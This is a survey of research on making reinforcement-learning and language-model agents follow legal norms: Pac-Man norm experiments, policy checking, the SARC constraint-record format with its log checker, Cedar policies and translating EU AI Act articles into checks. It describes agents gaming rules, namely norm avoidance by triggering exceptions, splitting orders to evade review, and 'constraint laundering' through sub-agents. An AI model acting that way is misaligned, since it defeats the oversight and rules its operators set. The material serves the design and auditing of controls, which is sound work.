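The test used a small version of Pac-Man, in which the player earns extra points by eating up to four ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues combined four norms: the player must not eat ghosts; it may eat blue ghosts; it must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100; and if it eats a ghost, it must stop for one turn. The table gives averages per game over 20 trained policies. A dash marks a norm that did not apply.

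| Norms | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten in breach | Deadline missed | Failed to stop | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (possible breaches counted) | DQN | 3.71 | 0.65 | 3.43 | 84% | 1,490 |
| Ban | PPO | 0.005 | – | – | 89% | 839 |
| Ban, blue permitted | DQN | 0.053 | – | – | 90% | 1,214 |
| Ban, blue permitted | PPO | 0.024 | – | – | 88% | 963 |
| Ban and deadline | PPO | 1.03 | 0.036 | – | 82% | 909 |
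| Ban and deadline | DQN | 0.093 | 0.406 | – | 18% | 44 |
| Ban, deadline and stop | PPO | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.003 | 90% | 1,030 |

The last row is the closest to the disclosure example. The agent had to break the ban to meet the deadline, but after eating a ghost it failed to stop only about 0.3% of the time. The penalties still guided the agent after a breach, which $G\neg\text{disclose}$ can't do.

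An agent can also underuse a permission. The DQN agent ate about 1.9 blue ghosts per game, roughly as many as without any norms, but the PPO agent ate only 0.73. Neufeld and colleagues think PPO had trouble telling the ghosts apart. The PPO agent still had the better violation record, because leaving a permission unused never counts as a breach. For the same reason, a compliance report that counts only breaches would not show that a hospital program was refusing lawful requests.

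The DQN agent with the ban and the deadline missed the deadline in about 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%. In the remaining half it did neither, which is possible only if its score never reached 100, so that the deadline never arrived. The agent may have played badly, since it won only 18% of its games, but the norm gave it no incentive to play better.

For a ban like the one on disclosure, even the best results are insufficient on their own, because a rate of 0.005 is about one breach in 200 games. The method also assumes that the labels, such as which ghost is which colour, are given. When agents learned from images instead, they could follow the simple ban, but training failed for every set of norms in which the ban conflicted with the deadline.

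### Checking a policy and editing it

A different line of work starts from a finished policy. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, check whether the policy meets an obligation stated in logic and change the policy if it doesn't. Their method requires a model of the environment with its transition probabilities.

In this logic, an agent ought to bring about an outcome if all its optimal strategies, meaning those with the highest expected reward, guarantee it. To check an obligation, the software computes the optimal policy, removes all other actions, and calculates whether the required outcome is likely enough. The check shows whether the reward leads to lawful behaviour, but not what the law requires, because a reward that favoured disclosure would give the agent an "obligation" to disclose whether or not the law required it.

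In the main example, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind, which blows it off course on 30% of its moves. It must avoid a playground with a probability of at least 0.75. The fastest route, with an expected reward of 142, usually crosses the playground. One method of editing the policy improved safety and reward at the same time, and ended with almost no risk but a reward below 110. A second method improved safety whenever the probability was below 0.75 and reward whenever it was above. This raised the reward to almost 120 but used nearly all the permitted risk, so the drone crossed the playground on about a quarter of its flights. With the second method, a designer who sets a threshold of 0.75 should therefore expect a probability of about 0.75, even though the best achievable here was 0.998.

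Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also deal with duties after a breach. They force the drone to make the forbidden move and then check the second duty from the state it reaches. For the hospital, the equivalent is to start from every state that can follow a disclosure and check that

$$P_{\ge 0.99}\bigl(F_{\le 3}\,\text{notify}\bigr)$$

holds there. This gives each breach a fresh starting point, so the earlier disclosure doesn't make the result false. Their checks of policies are fast enough for fairly large models, at 21 to 25 seconds for one with 50,000 states.

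Their treatment of an exception is less convincing. The drone may fly over the playground if it visits a checkpoint where staff inspect its cargo. Under their formula, a drone that is likely enough to cross the playground must also be likely enough to visit the checkpoint. They chose a policy that avoids the playground because it earned more reward than a policy that visits the checkpoint. But the formula doesn't fix the order of the two visits, so it would also allow a drone to cross the playground first and visit the checkpoint afterwards. Conditional permissions often depend on order, as when consent must be given before an act.

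*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) presents a method that starts with a policy meeting the obligation and changes one state's action at a time. The method accepts a change if it raises the reward and keeps the probability of meeting the obligation from that state above the threshold. The paper includes a proof that the resulting policy is lawful and that no single lawful change would improve it.

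The proof has a gap. Suppose the threshold is 40%, and the agent reaches a certain state in half of all runs and fails in the rest. From that state it always succeeds, so its overall success rate is 50%. If it switches to a more profitable action there that succeeds half the time, the change passes the test because 50% is above 40%, but the overall rate falls to 25%. Recalculating the probability from the starting state after every change would fix this.

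Even without the gap, the search can get stuck on a policy that is lawful but earns less reward than the optimum. Random exploration helped, but the best setting found the optimum in 42 of 100 trials on a model with only six states and a rule to avoid a hazard on the way to a goal. The method doesn't yet handle conflicting norms.

### Escaping a norm's conditions

When a rule has exceptions, an agent may be able to avoid the rule by bringing about the conditions for an exception itself. In the thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls this norm avoidance and builds a pipeline in which advisors representing different stakeholders argue about whether a norm applies. A learning agent then receives their verdict. An argument can defeat a norm, and a further argument can reinstate it. For example, a court order might defeat a ban on disclosure, and evidence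 that the order has expired would restore the ban. Another algorithm extracts such exceptions from data, so that designers don't have to write them all by hand.

Alcaraz noticed norm avoidance while testing the pipeline. Van der Torre presented the subject at DEON 2025, a conference on deontic logic, in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (2025). During the Covid-19 lockdowns, for example, some people adopted dogs because dog owners could go outside. In a version of Pac-Man, the player is allowed to eat an orange ghost in self-defence when next to it. Eating ghosts earns points, so an agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts.

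Six cases in the thesis show where Alcaraz draws the line.

| Situation | Source of the exception | Behaviour judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement if the road is blocked, and there is no detour | Outside event | Use the pavement |
| The same, but there is a detour | Outside event | Take the detour |
| An energy agent may buy from the national grid if it has used less than the optimal amount of shared energy, so it uses less | Agent | Use the optimal amount |
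| The same, but it uses less in order to share with neighbours | Agent | Share, then buy |
| A tram may speed if it is late, so it waits for more passengers | Agent | Leave on time |
| The same, but the stop is very busy | Agent | Wait, don't speed, and shorten the next stop |

Alcaraz tested three ways of ranking an agent's objectives. They produced correct behaviour in four, five and six cases, compared with one for an agent that only maximised reward. All three first minimise violations, then minimise departures from norms whose exceptions the agent triggered. The most successful ranking does not penalise an exception the agent triggered if it arose on a fully compliant route to another legitimate goal. The cases are tiny and deterministic, so they test whether the definitions match the author's judgement more than whether the method works in practice.

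The written definition doesn't quite match that judgement. It classes a departure from a norm as avoidance unless two conditions both hold: (1) an outside cause created the exception and no compliant route exists, and (2) the exception arose on a compliant route to one of the agent's goals, and that route couldn't avoid it. The agent that shares energy would therefore be classed as avoiding the norm, because it created the exception itself. The definition would fit the cases if either condition were enough. Alcaraz also accepts that people may disagree about the energy-sharing case, and suggests the second ranking for those who do.

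The test for who caused an exception is too broad for law because it holds the agent responsible if another available action would have made the exception less likely. Suppose the hospital program may disclose a record with the patient's consent or in an emergency. Asking for consent makes that exception more likely, so the program is responsible under the test, even though the law calls for it to ask. Delaying a patient's referral until the case becomes an emergency also makes an exception more likely, but this is clearly evasion. A specification can separate the two cases by stating, for each exception, whether the agent may bring about its condition. Here, the program may seek consent, provided that it asks honestly, but may not bring about an emergency.

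This doesn't settle cases in which the same act can have a good reason or a bad one. One tram may wait two minutes for a passenger in a wheelchair, and another may wait just as long to collect more fares. If the state records only the delay, no predicate can distinguish the two delays, and the trams' logs will be identical. If a sensor or a person can supply the reason, the designers can add it to the state.

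Otherwise, they can ask what the agent would have done without the exception, by retraining the tram in a simulator where it may never speed. If it then leaves on time, the permission to speed probably made it wait, but if it still waits, it had another reason. This resembles Alcaraz's distinction between people who adopted a dog to get outside and those who wanted one anyway. The test isn't conclusive, because two training runs can differ by chance, and it requires examining the policy and its training instead of a single log, much as Ashton expected for offences that depend on intent. It also doesn't show whether a reason is good enough. Waiting for more passengers serves the public as well as the operator, so whoever writes the rule has to say whether that justifies speeding later.

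Some avoidance is easier to prevent by changing the condition. The Pac-Man deadline depended on a score that the agent controlled. A deadline after 100 steps would have arrived however the agent played. Similarly, a limit on the total ordered from a supplier each week would stop the purchasing program from avoiding the signature rule by splitting an €18,000 order in two, whatever its reason.

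## Constraint records and the check of the log against them

A weekly limit on orders from one supplier takes one line of logic, but an inspector who finds that line in the purchasing program's files can't tell from it where the limit came from or how it is enforced. The limit might come from a statute, a contract or a habit of the finance department. The software might test each order before it goes out, or add up the week's orders on Friday evening. It might stop an order over the limit, hold it for a manager or only add a row to a report.

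A constraint record contains these facts next to the formula. Besanson's SARC format, named after state, action space, reward and constraints, comes with a sample file of such records, a simulation, and a program that checks an agent's log against the records.

### The fields of a record

Each SARC constraint has five fields: source, class, predicate, verification (where the software tests the rule) and response. It also needs an operating point, the threshold at which the rule fires and the error rates the company accepts. Besanson considers a rule that lacks any of these six to be only a comment. The sample file's entry for the rolling spending cap has all of them.

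| Field | Entry for the spending cap |
|---|---|
| Source | Operational: Finance Policy 4.2 |
| Class | Soft |
| Predicate | 24-hour total plus the order's amount is at most €500,000 |
| Operating point | Respond from €475,000; accept 5% false alarms and 2% missed cases |
| Verification | After the action, within 10 milliseconds |
| Response | Delay the next order |

The source shows that the cap is the company's own rule, so the finance department can change it without asking a lawyer. The entry for the supplier check cites Article 15 of the EU AI Act, on cybersecurity, although the duty to avoid sanctioned suppliers comes from sanctions law. An inspector who looked up the reference would find nothing about sanctions, and a lawyer searching the file for rules affected by a new sanctions law would miss the entry.

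The predicate alone makes the cap look much stricter than it is, because the response to exceeding it is only a delay of $e^{\min(x/50{,}000,\;5)}$ seconds, where $x$ is the excess in euros. An excess of €50,000 delays the program by 2.7 seconds and one of €100,000 by 7.4 seconds. The delay stays at 148 seconds for any excess of €250,000 or more. Even at that delay, the program could place about 580 orders a day, which at €10,000 each would total €5.8 million, more than eleven times the cap.

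The operating point matters most when a predicate relies on an uncertain score, such as an estimate of fraud. In Besanson's example, wrongly blocking an order has a loss of 1 and missing a violation has a loss of 100. A stricter threshold that raises false alarms from 1% to 5% of orders adds a loss of 4 per hundred orders. Leaving aside reviewers' time, the change is worthwhile if it prevents more than one missed violation in 2,500 orders.

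In the sample file, "true" has two meanings. For the spending cap and the supplier check, a true predicate means that the order is acceptable, but for the review of orders of €50,000 or more, it means that a manager has to decide. Software that read every predicate the first way would release the large orders and hold the small ones, so a record should state which value triggers the rule.

### Classes and checking points

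SARC has three classes of constraint, and the class largely determines where the software tests a rule.

| Class | Meaning | When the test runs | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | No behaviour may break it | Before the action, or during it if results arrive gradually | Block or abort |
| Soft | The program may break it at a declared cost | During or after the action | Log, slow down or adjust the reward |
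| Escalation | A person must decide | Before the action if the order itself is the trigger, after it if the outcome is | Suspend and wait for a ruling |

A pre-action gate, an action-time monitor and a post-action auditor run these tests, and an escalation router passes cases to people. The gate should check hard constraints, because a later test can only report damage already done. The monitor should check costs that build up while an action runs, such as rented computing time, because it can interrupt the action. The auditor can check soft constraints, since the penalty for violating one often depends on what the action did.

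A gate can check an order against the spending cap and delay it before it is placed, because the order's amount is known in advance. If the auditor enforces the cap instead, a program that has spent €470,000 can still place an order for €49,000, and only the next order is delayed.

When a manager changes an order, the software sends it back through the gate, so a manager who cuts an order from €60,000 to €45,000 and also switches the supplier can't bypass the supplier check. Besanson's pseudocode handles refused orders less well. After a refusal, the program returns to planning before it writes the log entry or advances the step counter. The router stores its own rulings, but the main log doesn't record the refusal, and the program could keep proposing orders that are refused without ever reaching its step limit.

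The class of a rule isn't always obvious. The sample file treats the €50,000 rule as an escalation constraint, while the simulation treats it as a hard constraint against placing such orders without approval. Both versions can lead to the same payments, but they produce different statistics because a large order counts as a routine referral in the first and an attempted violation in the second.

### Comparing the log with the records

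SARC's log has an entry for each executed action, with the state before and after it, the constraints evaluated, their outcomes, and the chain of people and programs behind the action. Besanson's checker runs four tests on every entry:

- Coverage: every constraint that applies to the action has a recorded result.
- Place: the result comes from a checking point that suits the constraint's class. A hard constraint that exists only in the prompt fails.
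- Response: every constraint that fired led to the response in its record.
- Authority: the log names who was behind the action, and their powers overlap.

The last test is needed because agents delegate, and each link in the chain can narrow the authority but never widen it. If a manager may buy anything, the purchasing program only furniture, and a sub-agent only computers, the chain can lawfully buy nothing. A sub-agent must also inherit the hard constraints of the agent that called it. Otherwise a program barred from using unverified suppliers could pass the order to one without that rule, which Besanson calls "constraint laundering". The test requires only that some shared authority exists. If the chain may buy furniture up to €10,000, a €15,000 furniture order still passes, and the gate needs a separate constraint to stop it.

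The checker's running time grows with the number of log entries multiplied by the number of constraints. A log of 1,000 orders with four constraints needs at most 4,000 comparisons of each kind. The checker needs no access to the language model, its prompts or the developers, so an outside auditor could run it.

The check, however, relies on the outcomes recorded in the log. Suppose a faulty gate evaluates the €50,000 rule on an order for €80,000 and records that the rule didn't fire. The entry passes all four tests, because the right constraint ran in the right place and the recorded outcome required no response. A stronger checker would recalculate each predicate from the logged amount. Kaptein and colleagues allow for this by requiring that identical inputs always give identical results. Their log keeps those inputs and the policy version in force, so an auditor can reproduce each decision.

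Recalculation can't detect an action that was never logged. SARC requires every action to pass through a checking point, but an auditor has to inspect the software's structure to confirm that this happens. For payments, the auditor can also simply compare the log with the bank statement. The log needs secure storage because it contains much of the sensitive data that the rules protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping the decisions widely readable for audit and restricting access to the contents of each step.

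A clean result means the system matched its specification. If the legal threshold for review fell to €40,000 and nobody updated the file, an unreviewed order for €45,000 would still pass every test. Besanson accepts this and describes such a system as auditable but not compliant.

### A simulated purchasing department

Besanson tested the format on simulated purchasing, with 1,000 orders in each of 50 runs. The median order was about €4,900, and 13.5% of orders went to first-time suppliers. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, first-time suppliers needed a review, and the program was supposed to slow down once it had spent €475,000 in 24 hours. Its reward was the total amount spent, a deliberately bad choice that pushed it towards breaking the rules.

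The table gives the average results per run for SARC and four simpler arrangements.

| Arrangement | Large orders without approval | Spending-limit overages | New suppliers without review | Cases sent to reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 | 0 |
| Filter on the model's text | 19.4 | 947.4 | 132.7 | 0 |
| Fixed workflow rules | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 | 0 |
| General policy engine | 0 | 937.1 | 0 | 133.8 |
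| SARC | 0 | 98.8 | 0 | 160.2 |

The results in the first column mostly follow from the assumptions in the set-up. In the chosen distribution, about 27 in 1,000 orders are above €50,000, and an audit after the action stops none of them. Besanson assumed that the text filter would catch a quarter. Two of the simpler arrangements reached zero, as SARC did, so this column shows the value of testing before the action rather than the value of SARC.

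The fall in overages from 937.1 to 98.8 has a similar explanation. Only SARC had a throttling response, and Besanson expects that a policy engine with the same response would do about as well. The simulated throttling must also have been far stronger than the delay in the sample file. Orders averaged about €10,000, so the program could place fewer than 50 a day, or one every half hour, without reaching the limit. A delay of at most 148 seconds can't slow a busy program that much.

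In another test, the software missed 10% of violations and enforcement failed 5% of the time. An average of 3.66 large orders per run went through without approval. Multiplication predicts almost the same number, because a violation gets through with probability $1-0.9\times0.95$, or 14.5%, and 14.5% of 26.8 is 3.9. The remaining violations depend on both the error rates and the number of large orders, since twice as many large orders would lead to twice as many violations at the same error rates. Besanson concludes that the remaining violations depend on errors in enforcement rather than on how often the environment offers a chance to break the rule, but the test didn't vary the number of large orders.

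The log checker found no discrepancies in the 50 SARC runs. This is weak evidence, because the simulator was built to produce logs in the required form. Planting faults in the logs would show whether the checker can find them.

The simulation also reports a delay per step, from zero for the audit to 21 milliseconds for SARC. Besanson assumed these figures and didn't measure them. Even delays several times longer would hardly matter next to a language-model call that takes tens of seconds, unless a check called a language model itself. Besanson advises against such checks because they would be slow and could return different results for the same input.

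### How many reviewers the rules need

SARC sent 160 cases to reviewers per 1,000 orders. At six minutes a case, that is 16 hours of work. Besanson uses a standard queueing formula to estimate how long a case waits. If cases arrive at random at a rate $\lambda$, and each of $c$ reviewers finishes cases at a rate $\mu$, the mean wait is

$$W_q=\frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{c\mu-\lambda},$$

where $P_{\text{wait}}$ is the probability that all the reviewers are busy. For two reviewers this simplifies to

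$$W_q=\frac{1}{\mu}\cdot\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho=\lambda/(c\mu)$ is utilisation, the share of their time that the reviewers spend on cases.

Two reviewers at six minutes a case can handle 20 cases an hour. In the simulation they received about 8.4 an hour, so utilisation was 42% and the mean wait was 77 seconds. Under the sample file, a large order is refused if no ruling arrives within 600 seconds. The mean wait would pass that limit at a utilisation of about 79%, or 15.8 cases an hour, and would exceed 25 minutes at 90%.

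These figures leave out the time a reviewer spends on the case. Adding it raises the mean at 42% utilisation from 77 to 437 seconds. Because handling times in the model vary widely around six minutes, about 26% of rulings would miss the ten-minute deadline even though the mean is below it. The company would therefore refuse about one large order in four by default, even with reviewers idle more than half the time. Hiring more reviewers can't solve this, because 19% of cases take longer than ten minutes even if someone starts on them at once.

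A longer deadline would work much better. Besanson ties the 600 seconds to the period in which someone can still undo the action, but the software holds these orders before placing them, so there is nothing to undo. The deadline only reflects how long the company is willing to wait. With a one-hour deadline, about one ruling in 10,000 would be late.

The sample file assigns orders from first-time suppliers to only one reviewer, who needs 30 minutes a case and can finish 16 in an eight-hour day. If 13.5% of orders come from first-time suppliers, that reviewer can't keep up with more than about 120 total orders a day. The simulation produced about seven first-time-supplier cases an hour but avoided the problem by sending them to the two faster reviewers.

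Besanson suggests telling the program about the constraints so that it proposes fewer orders that need review, and argues that halving the caseload can help an overloaded queue more than hiring. For two reviewers at 79% utilisation, either halving the cases or adding a third reviewer cuts the mean wait from 600 seconds to about 67. Telling the program the threshold also makes it easier for the program to avoid review by splitting orders.

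### Policy languages

Many companies already write access rules in a policy language, and some now use these languages for agents. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) in which every rule permits or forbids something. The second-signature rule might look like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"ApproveOrder", resource)
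when { resource.amount > 10000 && !resource.secondSignature };
```

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule. The order of the rules therefore makes no difference, and a new permission can't cancel an old ban. Cutler and colleagues kept the language simple enough for a solver to check, for example, whether two sets of rules allow the same requests. On three example applications, Cedar ran 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent.

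Open Policy Agent's developers describe it as a general-purpose policy engine. The calling software sends it structured data, receives a decision, and must then carry that decision out. Rego can also return structured data, so a company can write a rule that returns "escalate". Cedar can return only "allow" or "deny". *OpenKedge* (2026), a system for controlling changes that agents make, works around this by marking certain Cedar rules for human review and converting their results into a third decision.

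Both engines could run most SARC predicates at the gate. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a product that uses Cedar to test every tool request at a gateway outside the agent's code. Neither language requires an author to state where a rule comes from, whether it is soft, or what happens after a denial. A company could add these facts as annotations, but it would have to enforce that requirement itself. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) leaves evaluation of the predicate to one of these engines and adds rules for evidence, escalation, and replaying past decisions.

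Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so the calling software must calculate the 24-hour total for the spending cap and include it in the request. Dogwood, a newer AWS language, can calculate such values from earlier tool calls. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* checks whether someone approved the same stock and number of shares within the past hour. Dogwood can also sum values over a time window, but only within one session. A purchasing program with several sessions could therefore exceed the cap, as could two programs with separate totals. InfoQ (2026) reports that support for rules about what must eventually happen, such as a duty to notify, was still on the roadmap in August 2026. It adds that policies of this kind are meaningless without a trustworthy event log.

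Some instructions can't be expressed in a policy language. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates a clinical agent's 56-point policy into Cedar. Four of the policy's eight sections produced no rules because testing them would require a classifier that judges the agent's text.

### Scores for the whole path

Cedar's yes-or-no rules are a special case of the framework from Kaptein and colleagues. In their framework, each policy $j$ is a function

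$$\pi_j(A,P_i,s^*,\Sigma)\in[0,1]$$

that gives the probability that the next action breaks the policy. $A$ is the agent's identity, $P_i$ is its path so far, $s^*$ is the proposed action and $\Sigma$ is the state that all agents share. Ordinary access control ignores the path and always returns 0 or 1, whereas a policy against data leaks can give a score in between. If the most sensitive file read so far rates 3 on a scale of 5, sending an external email scores 0.6.

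The system combines the scores into the probability that the action breaks at least one policy,

$$v_i=1-\prod_j(1-\pi_j),$$

and then lets the action pass, pauses it for a correction or approval, or blocks it. The formula treats violations of different policies as independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 65%, so the system may block an action that no single policy finds worrying. If the ten policies all react to the same feature of the action, the true figure could be as low as 10%. In the implementation that Kaptein and colleagues describe, the scores only express how serious a concern is, so the combined figure isn't really a probability.

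The framework also limits expected violations across all of a company's agents, but it counts only the score of the last step in each task. Suppose an agent sends a confidential file at step 5, with a score of 0.8, and finishes at step 9 by saving a harmless note. If no other policy flags the note, the task adds nothing to the total. Counting the highest score in each task would avoid this.

These policies can express a wider range of rules about the past than Cedar can, but they have no fields for the source or class of a rule. The response depends on the combined score, so an inspector can't look up what happens when a particular rule fires. Besanson regards the two approaches as complementary, and a SARC record could use a path-based function as its predicate.

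### Two designs for financial firms

Two other designs connect the log more closely to the rules of one industry. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) tests an agent that answers compliance questions. The agent can search the rulebook, cite a provision, answer, or pass the question to a person. Its "constitution" consists of 16 principles based on the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. These principles supply part of the training reward and also the rules that a supervisor program enforces at run time. Each log entry for an intervention includes the principle behind it, which serves the same purpose as SARC's source field.

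On 12 questions with a simple non-learning agent, the supervisor cut the number of unsafe actions from four to one (a rate of 0.33 to 0.08). On eight questions with language models, it never intervened. Its main rule blocks answers that cite no provision, and the model cited something every time it answered. The rule doesn't test whether the provision exists, and the untrained model's score for valid citations was 0.50 in one run and 0.38 in the other. An inspector might therefore mistake a log without interventions for a sign of good behaviour.

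The tests are too small to support much more. The untrained model escalated all the questions that needed a person in one run and half of them in the other, under nominally identical settings. Only about a quarter of the eight questions needed a person, so the difference is probably a single question. Sarkar treats this instability as the main finding and asks for larger tests with repeated runs.

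*Compliant AI Infrastructure for Regulated Finance* (Kurz and Magg, 2025) proposes a design for firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. It sorts rules into prohibitions and obligations, and separates outputs that stay inside the firm from those that leave it. An output may leave only if it breaks no active prohibition and the firm can produce evidence for every active obligation. For an identity check on a new client, the evidence would include the document's digital fingerprint and origin, an authorised signature, a trusted timestamp and a retention period. Like SARC's log, this evidence shows that a check ran, but it also shows what the firm relied on.

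Before each regulated task, a compiler selects the rules that apply and issues a signed certificate. The certificate lists those rules, their order, the version of the policy store and a fingerprint of the task's context. An auditor can run the compiler again on the same inputs and should get the same list. The list helps with SARC's coverage test, which requires identifying the constraints that applied to an action.

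The design also lets the software stop early. If a client is under age, the software refuses a securities order at once and marks the remaining checks as "skipped by policy". SARC's checker would report those checks as missing unless the specification allowed the exception. A human reviewer can tighten the rules for a task, but can't switch off a decisive ban like this for anything that leaves the firm.

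The weakest point is the first step, which decides whether any legal rule applies to the task. If it finds none, the pseudocode allows the task immediately and skips all the later checks. The log records that decision, so an auditor can find a mistake afterwards, but nothing stops the task at the time. The log is a shared ledger that reveals later changes to its entries, though it can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it.

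Kurz and Magg have not tested the design. They argue that a small prototype would give misleading evidence about a system meant for whole institutions. That may be true of costs and delays, but a prototype could still test whether the compiler produces the same list twice and whether an auditor can find a planted error in the ledger.

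## From legal text to a machine-checkable constraint

A log can match its constraint records perfectly even if those records are based on a misreading of the law. Besanson divides the translation of law into software into four stages: the article, the obligation it creates, the constraint in the specification, and the check that runs. Getting from the article to the obligation takes legal interpretation, and the SARC format takes the result as input without checking it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, illustrates all four stages.

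### Article 14 as a purchasing rule

In the European Commission's text, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", with the power to override its output. For a purchasing agent, Besanson interprets this as a duty to hold every order above a set amount until a manager rules on it, and to refuse the order if no ruling arrives in time. The predicate is

$$\phi_{14}(s,a,t)=[\text{tool}(a)=\text{create\_po}]\wedge[\text{amount}(a)\ge 50{,}000],$$

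where "create_po" is the function that places a purchase order. If the predicate is true, the manager has 600 seconds to rule. Little of this comes from the statute.

| Part of the rule | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| People can oversee the system while it is in use | The statute |
| They can disregard, override or reverse its output | The statute |
| The rule applies to purchase orders | The company |
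| An order needs a ruling from €50,000 | The company |
| Procurement managers give the ruling | The company |
| They have 600 seconds | The company |
| No answer means refusal | SARC, which requires this of every escalation constraint |

Besanson acknowledges this and expects the company to set both numbers with its lawyers and the manager responsible. But the constraint's source field contains only the reference to Article 14. The reference would be the same for a threshold of €5,000 or €500,000, so a reader could easily think the law sets the amount.

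An amount in euros is also a questionable test. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it requires oversight in proportion to those risks, the system's autonomy and the context. That supports having a threshold, but price is a poor measure of those risks. Under this test, a manager must review a €60,000 order for desks but not a €900 order for the wrong safety harnesses.

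The rule covers only part of the article. People must be able to override the system in any situation, so the company also needs a way to stop a €4,000 order. The overseers must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes. A manager who approves every large order within five seconds would satisfy the constraint and leave no violations in the log, but few people would call that effective oversight.

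The meaning can also shift in the steps after the interpretation, which Besanson describes as mechanical. The interpretation covers orders "above" the €50,000 threshold, while the predicate also catches an order of exactly that amount. This difference is harmless, but a more serious one could appear if the company later added a function for amending orders, because the predicate names only the function that creates them. The program could then create an order for €40,000 and raise it to €90,000 without a ruling.

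### The supplier check and Article 15

The same sample file wrongly cites Article 15 for the supplier check, which is based on sanctions law. In the European Commission's text, the article's cybersecurity paragraph covers outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change how it behaves, for example by tampering with its training data. Elsewhere, Besanson derives from Article 15 a rule that an agent must not be able to bypass a tool that refuses a request. The supplier check runs inside such a tool, which may explain the citation, but the rule only concerns how well the software protects the check, not what the check looks for.

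Citing the wrong source for the supplier check could lead someone to remove it. A compliance officer might decide that a program that buys furniture isn't high-risk and delete every rule that cites the AI Act, or might switch those rules off until the postponed articles apply. Either way, the company would stop checking suppliers while sanctions law still applied.

The format does not catch this mistake. SARC requires an entry in the source field, but the log checker never reads it, so a reference to an unrelated law would also pass. One remedy would be to add a field that quotes the words the predicate implements. For the order rule, the author could quote the power to override the system's output. When writing the supplier check, the author would have found nothing in Article 15 to quote and would probably have noticed the error.

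### What the text leaves out

"Effectively" is an open term, a word whose application depends on the circumstances. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) gives "reasonable distance" and "due care" as further examples, and points out that legal drafters choose such words to keep the law flexible. A specification writer has to decide who will judge whether such a term applies, and when. The writer can decide in advance for every case by setting a fixed number, or use an escalation constraint to leave the judgement to a person who can see the case, which adds a delay.

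Even a rule without open terms can mean something different from its text. *A Normal Form for Representing Legal Norms* (Sasdelli, Steffes et al., 2025) gives an example from German traffic law. An object blocks a self-driving car's lane, and a solid line separates the lane from oncoming traffic. The traffic regulation forbids drivers to cross or straddle a solid line, so a formula based on that sentence makes the car wait until its lane is clear. German courts, however, let drivers cross the line to pass an obstacle, an exception the regulation doesn't mention.

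The exception doesn't cover moving vehicles or vehicles that have stopped because of traffic. Neither counts as an obstacle, and going round either is overtaking. A self-driving car may therefore cross the line to pass a parked car but not a car waiting in a queue, even though the two can look identical to a camera.

Sasdelli and colleagues conclude that formalisation has to start from the legal norm, which people derive by interpreting sources such as legislation, court decisions, contracts, customs and legal scholarship. A formula that includes everything these sources treat as relevant is more faithful but harder to use. For example, the distance a driver must keep when passing a stationary vehicle depends partly on whether people are visible inside, so the passing car must be able to detect them. The computing power needed to check a manoeuvre can also grow exponentially with the formula's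 level of detail.

Exceptions can also depend on other statutes, which can make a rule harder to formalise than it looks. The one numerical rule in Article 14 requires at least two people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The predicate for a border agency therefore depends on the law of the country that uses the system, and an amendment to that law can make the predicate wrong even if Article 14 stays the same.

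### Versions and sign-off

Besanson recommends that companies manage their interpretations of the law much as they manage software. Every predicate, threshold and response should have an owner, an approval record, an effective date and a change history. Legal, compliance, business and engineering staff should all sign off. This is meant to keep rules from falling behind, unnoticed, when courts change how they interpret the law.

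A version history lets an inspector see which rule applied to an order in November and who approved it. Suppose the company lowers its threshold from €50,000 to €40,000 on 1 January. An order for €45,000 placed on 30 December complied without a ruling, but the log checker can confirm this only by applying the old version. The company also has to decide which version applies to an order that the program proposes on 31 December and places on 2 January.

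The sample file has no fields for an owner, an approval or an effective date, and its only version numbers appear to be those of the format. Unlike the log entries of Kaptein and colleagues, the ones it defines don't record which version of the specification was in force, so an auditor would have to work this out from the company's archives.

Sign-off helps only if the people who sign compare the rule with the law. Four departments could easily have approved the reference to Article 15. The signers also need to notice when the law changes. An amendment comes with a published text and a date, as when the EU postponed Article 14 in July 2026. A court ruling can change what a sentence requires without changing its wording, so software that compares the old and new texts won't detect the change. Someone has to follow the case law for each rule, and naming an owner at least makes clear whose job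 that is.

### Translations that run

Language models can now draft a formula from a legal text, but it is harder to check that the formula means the same as the text, because code can run and still misstate the law. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes attempts at this translation with a model from January 2024. One of the resulting programs contained a check that was always true and so could never have found a breach. Newer models should translate better, according to the paper, but some pitfalls don't depend on the model. For example, Wolfram Language's distance function ignores altitude, so it returns zero for two points 400 km apart vertically.

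Zin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 20 rules that German courts had derived from the solid-line sign. The model translated each rule into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. It got 12 right when given 19 worked examples in ordinary English, and 11 when the rules and examples were in a more regular form of English. A third prompt had no examples but told the model to work in stages, first identifying who may do what under which conditions and then describing the road scene. With this prompt, it got 15 right. It is uncertain whether the staged prompt is better than the first, because their results differed on only five rules, with the staged prompt right on four and the first prompt right on one.

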